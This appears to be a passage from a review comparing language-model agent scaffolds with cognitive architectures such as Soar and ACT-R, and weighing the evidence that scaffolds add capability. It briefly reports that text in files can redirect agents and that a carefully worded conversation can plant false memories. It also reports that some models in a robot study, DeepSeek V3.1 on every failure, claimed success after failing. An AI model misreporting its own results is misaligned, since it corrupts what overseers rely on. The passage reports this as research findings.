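Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, populated a small simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by ChatGPT. A character's whole history would not fit into a prompt, so each one had a memory stream, which was a list of its observations in plain sentences. To find the memories that mattered in a situation, the scaffold scored every one of them and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

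score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the scaffold stores the memory. For example, it rated cleaning a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8. Relevance is how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation, which the scaffold measures by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The scaffold then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1.

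Suppose a character is looking for the car keys. The memory of putting them on the kitchen table last night might score 0.8 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.8. This morning's quarrel with a friend might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, a total of 1.7. The quarrel scores almost as high, despite having little to do with the keys, because it is recent and important.

ACT-R's activation works along similar lines, since it also adds a term for past use to a term for the present context. The details are quite different:

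| | Generative Agents | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | By the same 0.5% every game hour | Fast at first, then more and more slowly |
| Repeated use | Only the latest retrieval counts | Every past use adds something |
| Importance | The language model's rating | No separate term |
| Relevance | Similarity of meaning | Learned associations, weaker for items that occur in many facts |
| Result | As many top memories as fit into the prompt | One fact, whose activation also sets the retrieval time |

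In ACT-R, a single use of a memory contributes about 80% less to its activation after 24 hours than after one hour. Over the same period, 0.995ʰ falls by 11%. Rescaling leaves little of the remaining curve visible. If the newest memory is from this moment and the oldest is from 48 hours ago, one from 24 hours ago gets 0.47, almost halfway between their scores. In a simulation that lasted two days, the formula was therefore close to a straight line and did not reflect the shape of human forgetting.

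The agents also drew conclusions from their memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gave the model the agent's latest 100 memories and had it suggest three questions it could answer from them. The scaffold then retrieved memories relevant to each question, had the model infer insights from them, and stored these as new memories, called reflections. Without reflections, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, but with them he chose a fellow student who shared his interest in research.

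To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents with parts of the memory stream switched off, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for scoring players of multiplayer games:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
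| Paid online workers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of its memories | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two. Each type of memory evidently improved believability, which is different from capability. The experiment also provides no evidence for the scoring formula, because the researchers never removed recency, importance or relevance separately.

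Park and colleagues credit Newell with pioneering cognitive architectures and discuss Soar, ACT-R and ICARUS, whose agents they considered limited by hand-written procedures. But they do not credit ACT-R for their retrieval formula, so it is unclear whether they took the idea from it.

Wray and colleagues compared the memory stream with episodic memory in people and in Soar, and found only a partial match. The agents cannot deliberately construct a cue and search for a particular event. Retrieval also depends on similarity of meaning, whereas people tend to recall an event when they return to its original setting, such as a childhood home. Wray and colleagues describe reflection as happening after every 100 observations, but it is triggered by the total importance of recent events.

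### Voyager and stored skills

In *Voyager*, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a language-model agent a procedural memory that grows. The agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. GPT-4 suggests a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a short program to do it. The scaffold runs the program and returns any errors, along with messages from the game such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 then revises the program, up to four rounds in all. If a second copy of GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, the scaffold adds the program to a skill library.

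The scaffold indexes each program by a numerical representation of its description. For a new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best and includes them in the prompt, so GPT-4 can build on them. For example, a program for fighting zombies can call an earlier one for making a sword.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by putting the agent into a new world, with nothing in its inventory and tasks it had not done before. The table gives the average number of prompts it needed, out of a maximum of 50:

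| New task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (failed once in three runs) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve runs on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's skills. Each task had only three runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. In the main experiment, where Voyager started with an empty library, the benefit was less consistent. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 prompts with the library and 29 without it, but it took slightly longer to reach stone tools with the library (11 prompts against 9). Other parts of the scaffold also mattered. Voyager discovered 93% fewer items when the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, and 73% fewer without the check on whether a task was complete.

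Voyager's library does much the same job as chunking in Soar, since both save the results of problem-solving so that the work doesn't have to be repeated. But Soar works out when a new rule applies, while Voyager saves the program as GPT-4 wrote it. The program is general only if GPT-4 followed the prompt's request to make it "generic and reusable", and GPT-4 has to decide each time whether the program applies.

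Wang and colleagues cite 92 works, none of them about cognitive architectures. They may have absorbed the idea indirectly, but they seem to have met the same need and found their own solution.

### Sub-agents, hooks and substates

A subagent in Claude Code resembles a substate in Soar. Claude Code can pass part of its work to a subagent, which runs its own loop in a separate context window. In an example from Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, a subagent reads many files to research a question and returns only its key findings.

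Soar creates a substate automatically when it reaches an impasse, and the type of impasse specifies what is missing. In Claude Code, the model or the user chooses to delegate to a subagent, often just to keep the main context window uncluttered. A subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, while a substate stays linked to the situation that produced it. When a subagent finishes, its summary goes into the conversation, but Claude Code has no equivalent of Soar's chunking to turn the result into a rule for next time.

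Claude Code has something close to a production rule, called a hook. A hook runs a script whenever a certain event occurs, for example to check the code after every edit or to block a dangerous command. The model doesn't decide whether the hook runs. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time, because an instruction in the prompt is "a request, not a guarantee".

### Inheritance or convergence?

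Fan and Lan made the broadest comparison so far, covering the literature up to 26 July 2026. They examined ten older architectures, eight families of general agent software and 42 systems built around particular mechanisms. They counted a match only if something in the newer system triggered a similar change of state and at least one property of the older mechanism survived, so a shared label such as "memory" was not enough.

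Each match received two separate codes. The first describes the relation: documented inheritance, the same structure, the same function by different means, or a similar organisation with no sign of borrowing. The second is a score from 0 to 4 for how deeply the newer system implements the mechanism. A shared idea gets 0, a mechanism that acts automatically gets 3, and one that also learns from its results gets 4.

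Nine of the ten architectures have a modern counterpart at level 3 or 4. The exception is Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs contributed to a shared partial solution. But Fan and Lan classify only one of the 19 matches in their detailed list as documented inheritance. It is a hybrid of language models with belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs, in which an agent commits to goals and plans. In 13 of the matches, the newer system performs the same function by different means.

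Many of the individual mechanisms therefore exist already. Fan and Lan found five combinations that no system in their sample had:

| Older source | Missing combination | What agents had separately |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | One law linking a memory's availability, its retrieval time and the usefulness of acting on it | Learned policies for storing and retrieving memories |
| Soar | A typed impasse, an isolated substate and a compiled result | Error diagnosis, reversible branches, learning from failure |
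| LIDA | Competition for a small workspace, broadcast, and learning what to admit | Broadcasting in one system, learned selection of agents in others |
| BDI and MIDCA, which monitors its own reasoning | Lasting intentions, rules for reconsidering them, and authority to change method | Plan revision, and redesign of the agent between trials |
| EPIC and Sigma | One measure of uncertainty that governs resources, interruptions and stopping | Schedulers, and agents that ask for help when unsure |

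Soar combines into a single process three steps that today's agent systems handle separately. PALADIN classifies tool errors and chooses a recovery for each type. Shepherd can return to an earlier point and try a different branch without losing the original. AgentHER and Reflexion learn from failed attempts.

The list originally had a sixth item, about governing a library of skills. Fan and Lan removed it when they found that a system called GraSP already had the whole combination. GraSP selects skills based on their past success, checks each step, repairs failures and replans if the repairs don't work. Fan and Lan claim only that researchers could test the other five combinations, not that these would improve agents.

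One person did the coding, which was provisional, and a second author was due to repeat it. At least one code needs checking, because Fan and Lan cite the match between EPIC and AIOS, an operating system for agents, as an example of similar organisation with no sign of borrowing, but their list classifies it as the same function by different means. Each score reflects the deepest example they found, so a 4 does not mean that the mechanism is common. Engineers can also borrow an idea without citing it, so a lack of documented borrowing does not prove that they arrived at it independently.

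Even with these reservations, the pattern suggests that common needs explain most of the resemblance. When scaffold builders had a real choice of mechanism, they usually chose a different one from Soar's or ACT-R's. The older researchers deserve credit for identifying the needs early and working out detailed solutions, but on this evidence they had little direct influence on the scaffolds.

### A forecast from the Soar tradition

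In their 2025 paper, Wray, Kirk and Laird also predicted what language-model agents would need next. Laird has led the work on Soar for decades, so their predictions are a good test of whether experience with an old architecture helps in foreseeing the problems of new agents. They named two patterns that researchers had not explored enough.

One was reconsideration, or checking whether an earlier commitment still makes sense. Suppose a coding agent is repairing a module and learns that the team plans to delete it. The agent should drop the repair, but language models tend to continue what they have started. By July 2026, a few systems addressed parts of this problem. Devil's Advocate reflects on its plan before and after each action and can backtrack. Cognitive Control Architecture compares an agent's actions with a graph of what it is supposed to be doing and intervenes when they diverge,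 though only for security. Some of this work may be older than Wray and colleagues' forecast. Fan and Lan still list a general way to continue, suspend or abandon a commitment among the missing combinations. Wray and colleagues were therefore right that this was a gap, and it has only partly closed.

The other pattern was knowledge compilation, of which chunking is an example. Wray and colleagues counted Voyager as an early case but found little work that compiled knowledge continuously, as Soar does. Reflexion, for instance, writes down lessons from failed attempts, which help when it repeats a task but hardly at all on other tasks. R1-Soar had the same weakness. Compiled skills have since become an active research area. SkVM turns skills into faster programs, monitors how they perform, recompiles them after repeated failures and restores the earlier version if a new one does worse. In commercial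 practice, a person often still does the compiling. Anthropic, for example, advises users to save a procedure as a skill once they have pasted it into the chat three times.

Wray and colleagues also expected that as compiled knowledge became more common, agents would have utility problems, in which stored knowledge hinders an agent more than it helps. They thought agents would need special techniques to handle this, as Soar had. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that too many additions can make the agent less effective, because skills may not trigger correctly or the model may lose track of the user's conventions. Claude Code therefore keeps only short descriptions of skills in the context window and loads the full text when needed. CURATOR, one of the memory systems in Fan and Lan's sample, chooses what to keep by estimating each item's value minus its harm, per byte of storage. *Beyond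 Memory Leaderboards* (2026) similarly concludes that compressing memory often matters more than accumulating it.

The prediction looks largely right, although the problem has taken a different form. In Soar, learned rules took too long to match. In today's agents, stored text crowds the context window and makes relevant information harder for the model to find. A manufacturer's warning is also weaker evidence than the timings Tambe and colleagues published for Soar.

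Wray and colleagues made these forecasts before the results were known, so the forecasts deserve more credit than a general resemblance between Soar and a scaffold. But language-model agents already existed by then, and anyone who has managed a growing library of programs might have expected trouble. The forecasts don't show that Soar's designers in the 1980s, who expected an agent's knowledge to consist of rules, foresaw language-model agents.

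### Control and content

The comparison is weakest on control. What a Soar agent learns cannot change the procedure that selects its operators. Wray and colleagues point out that language models mix control with content. The same text that gives a model information also influences what it does next, so a sentence in a file or an old note can redirect the agent. Park and colleagues warned that a carefully worded conversation might convince one of their characters that something had happened when it had not.

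The boundary between memories is unclear for the same reason. One character in the simulated town described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". This wasn't in the memory stream; the language model had added what it knew about the 18th-century economist. A Soar agent has facts about a neighbour only if someone or something put them into its memories, but a scaffold can't keep the model's general knowledge out of the agent's personal history.

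Stored plans have a related weakness. An intention in a BDI system has a fixed meaning, and definite rules determine when the agent drops it. Fan and Lan observe that if an agent stores its intention as a sentence, the sentence's meaning in practice depends on how the model later interprets it.

Wray and colleagues expected this mixture to produce patterns that the older architectures never had. Their example is an agent that has the model check each of its own responses before continuing. Because the check comes from the same model, it can be as unreliable as the response and might itself need checking, with no natural place to stop. Soar's fixed selection procedure doesn't have this problem.

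Engineers have moved some control back into ordinary code. Hooks do this for single events. Claude Code also has dynamic workflows, in which a script determines which subagents run and in what order. While the script runs, control is as fixed as in Soar, but the language model wrote the script for that particular job.

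## Does added cognitive structure make language-model agents more capable?

A scaffold with a memory and a decision cycle much like Soar's can succeed for reasons unrelated to either. To find out what the structure contributes, researchers must run the same model in different scaffolds, or different models in the same scaffold. Such comparisons are rare, partly because they are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs on one group of benchmarks at about $46,000, and a single run with a leading model can cost up to $2,829.

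### The same model in different scaffolds

*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of AI test results, includes a useful comparison from CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents. Three scaffolds used the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Scaffold | Model | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | $111 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 45.1% | $166 |
| Cocoa Agent | GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | $342 |
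| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | $301 |
| Cocoa Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | $186 |

With GPT-5.4, each of the two better scaffolds scored 8.5 points more than Cocoa Agent at less than half the cost. Changing the model changed the score by 11.1 points in OpenClaw and 5.9 in Cocoa Agent, so on this benchmark the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice between leading models. But the scaffolds probably differ in many ways, such as their prompts, tools and error handling. We can't tell from the scores which of these differences helped, and the better scaffold may not be the one that more closely resembles a mind.

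Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of research papers, a scaffold specialised for this task, CORE-Agent, beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs. A specialised scaffold contains some of its designers' knowledge of the task, so the advantage may come from something closer to TacAir-Soar's hand-written tactics than to Soar's decision cycle.

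Scaffolds can also appear to help when they don't. Kapoor and colleagues threw out their results for one customer-service scaffold because data leakage had given the agent access to information it shouldn't have had. They found the problem only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far different scaffolds agree about which models are best. If the number of tasks is very large, their measure reduces to

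agreement = M/(M + C)

where M is the variance in the models' general ability and C is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If the two are equal, agreement is 0.5. At 1, every scaffold ranks the models in the same order, and at 0, a ranking from one scaffold is no guide to the ranking from another. Across 22 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. Most of the benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues' collection had only two scaffolds, so the individual figures are rough, but at the low end a claim that one model is better than another means little unless it names the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score.

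### Different models in the same scaffold

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built a robot agent that closely resembles a traditional cognitive architecture. A language model does the planning, with a scratchpad and its context window as working memory and a searchable store of reports on past tasks as episodic memory. In a simulated home, the robot had to put three objects into a cupboard and then swap two of them, which requires temporarily putting one down elsewhere.

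Three of the four models always completed the first task, and the fourth did so 80% of the time. On the swap, success ranged from 44% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for Claude 4 Sonnet, though Claude had only 16 attempts. In early trials, smaller models with around 24 billion parameters could not carry out the actions in sequence at all. The structure was the same in every case, so it could not make up for a weak model.

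Episodic memory reduced the number of actions the robot took, but its effect on success was inconclusive. This is disappointing because the objects and the robot started in the same places every time, which should have made past experience unusually useful. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false memories were partly to blame. The agent stored each attempt with its own judgment of whether it had succeeded, and three of the four models often reported success after failing. DeepSeek V3.1 did so every time it failed. The researchers did not compare their design with another architecture or with a plain tool-using agent.

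### How much of the progress came from models?

None of these studies ran old and new models in both old and new scaffolds, which is the least that a proper estimate would require. Even that would not give a single answer if some models suit some scaffolds better. Suppose the scores were as follows:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

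The total gain is 50 points. If the model is changed first, the model adds 30 points and the scaffold adds 20. If the scaffold is changed first, the scaffold adds 5 points and the model adds 45. The model's share of the gain is therefore 60% or 90%, depending on the order.

The real evidence is much patchier. *Every Eval Ever* lists scores for the CORE-Agent scaffold of 35.6% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 51.1% with the later Claude Opus 4.1, at almost six times the cost. The still newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42.2%. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the drop is four tasks and may be due to chance, but the 2024 scaffold may also have been a poor fit for a model from late 2025.

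A reasonable guess is that better models account for well over half of the progress in agents since 2023. The basic loop of thinking, acting and reading the result has changed little since then, and a weak model fails even in a fairly elaborate scaffold. Scaffolds still contribute enough to matter to anyone paying for an agent.

### A Soar agent that checks a language model's answers

Soar's developers have put the language model inside the architecture, as a source of knowledge. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent for a simulated office robot that learned new tasks from several sources at once, including human instruction and its own search. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, STARS.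 STARS belongs to the same line of work as Rosie, but it prompts GPT-3 for the goals that a human teacher would otherwise have to explain.

When the robot is tidying a kitchen and needs to know where a mug belongs, STARS gets several candidate answers from the language model. It then simulates using each one to check whether it can parse the sentence, see the objects mentioned, and do what the answer requires with its single arm. If an answer involves putting away the dish rack, for example, the agent tells the model that the rack is not grabbable and asks again. GPT-4 then picks the most sensible of the answers that pass these checks.

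Kirk and colleagues tested each part on three simulated tasks involving 58 different objects. The table shows how much of each task the agent completed without human help:

| Version of the agent | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with examples | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| More candidate answers | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Candidates, checked and repaired | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
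| Checked and repaired, with GPT-4 choosing | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Extra candidates did not help until the agent could check them, and having GPT-4 choose among them did not help without those checks either. The full version used three to six times as many tokens as simple prompting.

When a person could accept or reject the proposed goals, the agent completed every task. The next time, it completed them all again without consulting the language model or asking for help, because Soar had stored what it learned as rules. This learning is the clearest benefit of the architecture itself in any of these experiments.

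The benefit of the checks is harder to interpret. More than 70% of the answers about the kitchen were unusable to the agent, but this was partly because of its limited English, which a modern language model would not share. An ordinary program with a list of visible objects might also have been able to do the checking. In *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models*, Joshi and Ustun (2023) found it unclear how the steps in STARS relate to Soar's levels of control. They proposed, but did not test, a design in which the architecture would query the language model when it reached an impasse and then choose the action itself. Kirk and colleagues did not compare STARS with a language-model agent that controlled the robot directly.

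Several other groups also want to use language models so that people don't have to write knowledge by hand. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) uses models to turn ordinary problem descriptions into specifications that an existing reasoning system can use. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) reports an initial experiment in which a model gathers knowledge for a knowledge-based system. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose Soar agent would verify a language model's answers, but it tests only small pieces of the idea with ChatGPT.

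### Language models that write Soar rules

*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write Soar's rules. It gave the model a description of a problem, some documentation on Soar and examples of working rules. Soar ran the resulting rules. A model given a second prompt, called the critic, then studied what had happened and suggested improvements, and the cycle repeated.

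The problems were 100 water-jug puzzles. A typical one is to measure out exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. Success meant producing rules that solved the puzzle within 500,000 decisions:

| Method | All puzzles | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written rules | 84% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini, one example and no feedback | 55% | 76% | 20% |
| Qwen, one example and no feedback | 66% | 84% | 47% |
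| NL2GenSym with Gemini | 86% | 96% | 77% |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 91% | 96% | 87% |

The models never wrote a working set of rules without an example. With the full system, their rules needed less than twice the minimum number of decisions on average, while the hand-written rules needed more than 3,000 times the minimum.

That last comparison is much less impressive than it sounds. With jugs of 7 and 9 litres, there are at most 8 × 10 = 80 combinations of whole litres, so any program that keeps a record of the combinations it has visited can search them all almost instantly. The hand-written rules were deliberately basic and could lead to hundreds of thousands of aimless decisions. One improvement the models found was to avoid returning to earlier combinations, a standard search technique.

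Feedback did help, since success fell by 23 percentage points when Yuan and colleagues removed the critic. But the models working from one example couldn't correct their mistakes, whereas the full system reached its best rules for one puzzle on the 17th attempt. A fairer test would have given the models the same number of attempts, with error messages from Soar but no critic or store of cases. Yuan and colleagues also didn't ask the models to solve the puzzles directly, so the experiment can't show whether the models could do more with Soar than without it.

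The paper concludes that good architecture can matter more than model size, because a smaller Gemini model using the paper's system beat a larger one without it. A small model with feedback can beat a large one without it, but the larger model might have done better still with the same help.

### Training a language model on ACT-R's choices

Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive LLMs*, tried to transfer ACT-R's way of making decisions into a language model. They built an ACT-R model of a person deciding which of two stages of a production line to speed up, to save time without causing many more defects. The ACT-R model made 2,012 simulated decisions as it progressed from novice to expert. Wu and colleagues then trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to predict these decisions.

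The trained model correctly predicted 66% of the decisions it had not seen, compared with 48% for guessing and 36% for Llama before training. These figures are weak support for the method. With only two possible answers, reversing all of the untrained model's answers would have been right 64% of the time. The score also measured agreement with ACT-R, including its novice choices, so a higher score did not necessarily mean better decisions about the factory.

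In a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues added full records of ACT-R's reasoning to the information used for prediction, but this made no significant difference. If ACT-R's internal steps contained something useful that Llama lacked, adding them should have improved the predictions, although the researchers used only 240 records and had to force them into a common length.

### Templates, automated search or stronger models?

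Given these experiments, designers of new agents can borrow a structure, have a computer search for one, or keep the scaffold simple and rely on the model. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue for borrowing. They define a template as a set of jobs for language models or tools, with connections that determine where each one's output goes. One example is the Modular Agentic Planner, which has separate modules for jobs such as breaking down the task, proposing actions, predicting their results and checking for errors. Its designers based it on theories of the prefrontal cortex, and it did well on planning problems such as the Tower of Hanoi.

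Other templates come from older algorithms. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel in an unfamiliar building with 20 offices. With an algorithm called posterior sampling, it picks a plausible office, tries it and learns from the result, so it needs about ten tries on average. With information-directed sampling, it also considers actions that are useful only for what they reveal, so it might check the building directory first and then go straight to the right office. In a small test on a code-guessing game, language agents that followed information-directed sampling came closer to the best possible strategy than those that followed posterior sampling, as theory would suggest. Liu and colleagues hope that such rankings will often carry over from algorithms to agents, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

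Supporters of automated design want a program to try many agent designs, score them on sample tasks and develop the best ones further. Liu and colleagues object that people who need agents for high-stakes work, such as healthcare, seldom have enough data for this, and that the resulting designs are hard to interpret. They also expect automated search to produce designs much like those researchers already know. They may be right, but then using the known designs as templates would mainly save time and computation, and a search could still improve on them.

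Liu and colleagues reject the suggestion that researchers should look for one best design, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. This is a weak reply because people want agents for a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and these have a lot in common. General-purpose language models already succeed at so many of them that a single simple design might work for a large share.

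Their case also rests on a survey of designs that worked. The survey doesn't show how many borrowed designs failed, or how the successful ones would compare with a simple scaffold using the same model and budget.

### Structure that a better model no longer needs

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that templates can become outdated. Early scaffolds often prompted a model to divide a problem into parts. If Alisa has 5 apples and Ben has 2 more than Alisa, the model would first work out that Ben has 7, then find the total of 12. Models trained to reason can often do this without a scaffold. Many divide-and-conquer scaffolds predate such models, and Liu and colleagues regard it as an open question how to make these scaffolds useful again, perhaps on longer tasks.

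There is some evidence on the other side. In a system called CodeAdapt, models without special training in reasoning could write and run code over several turns. They outperformed their reasoning-trained counterparts on a range of tasks and used fewer tokens. Structure can therefore sometimes replace training, at least when it gives the model a tool. But a developer can usually give the reasoning-trained model the same tool too.

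Instructions on how to think are probably the part of a scaffold most likely to become unnecessary, because a developer can train a model to follow the same steps without them. This is Sutton's bitter lesson on a small scale. Checks against the outside world and memory that persists between sessions should stay useful for longer, because they supply information that a model can't get by reasoning, such as which objects are on a kitchen table.

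A useful check may need to change as models improve. A modern model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that STARS caught in GPT-3's answers, but the agent would still reject good answers that its parser couldn't handle. Developers can test whether each component still helps by removing one at a time whenever a new model appears. Kirk and colleagues ran such tests, but only with the language models of the time.
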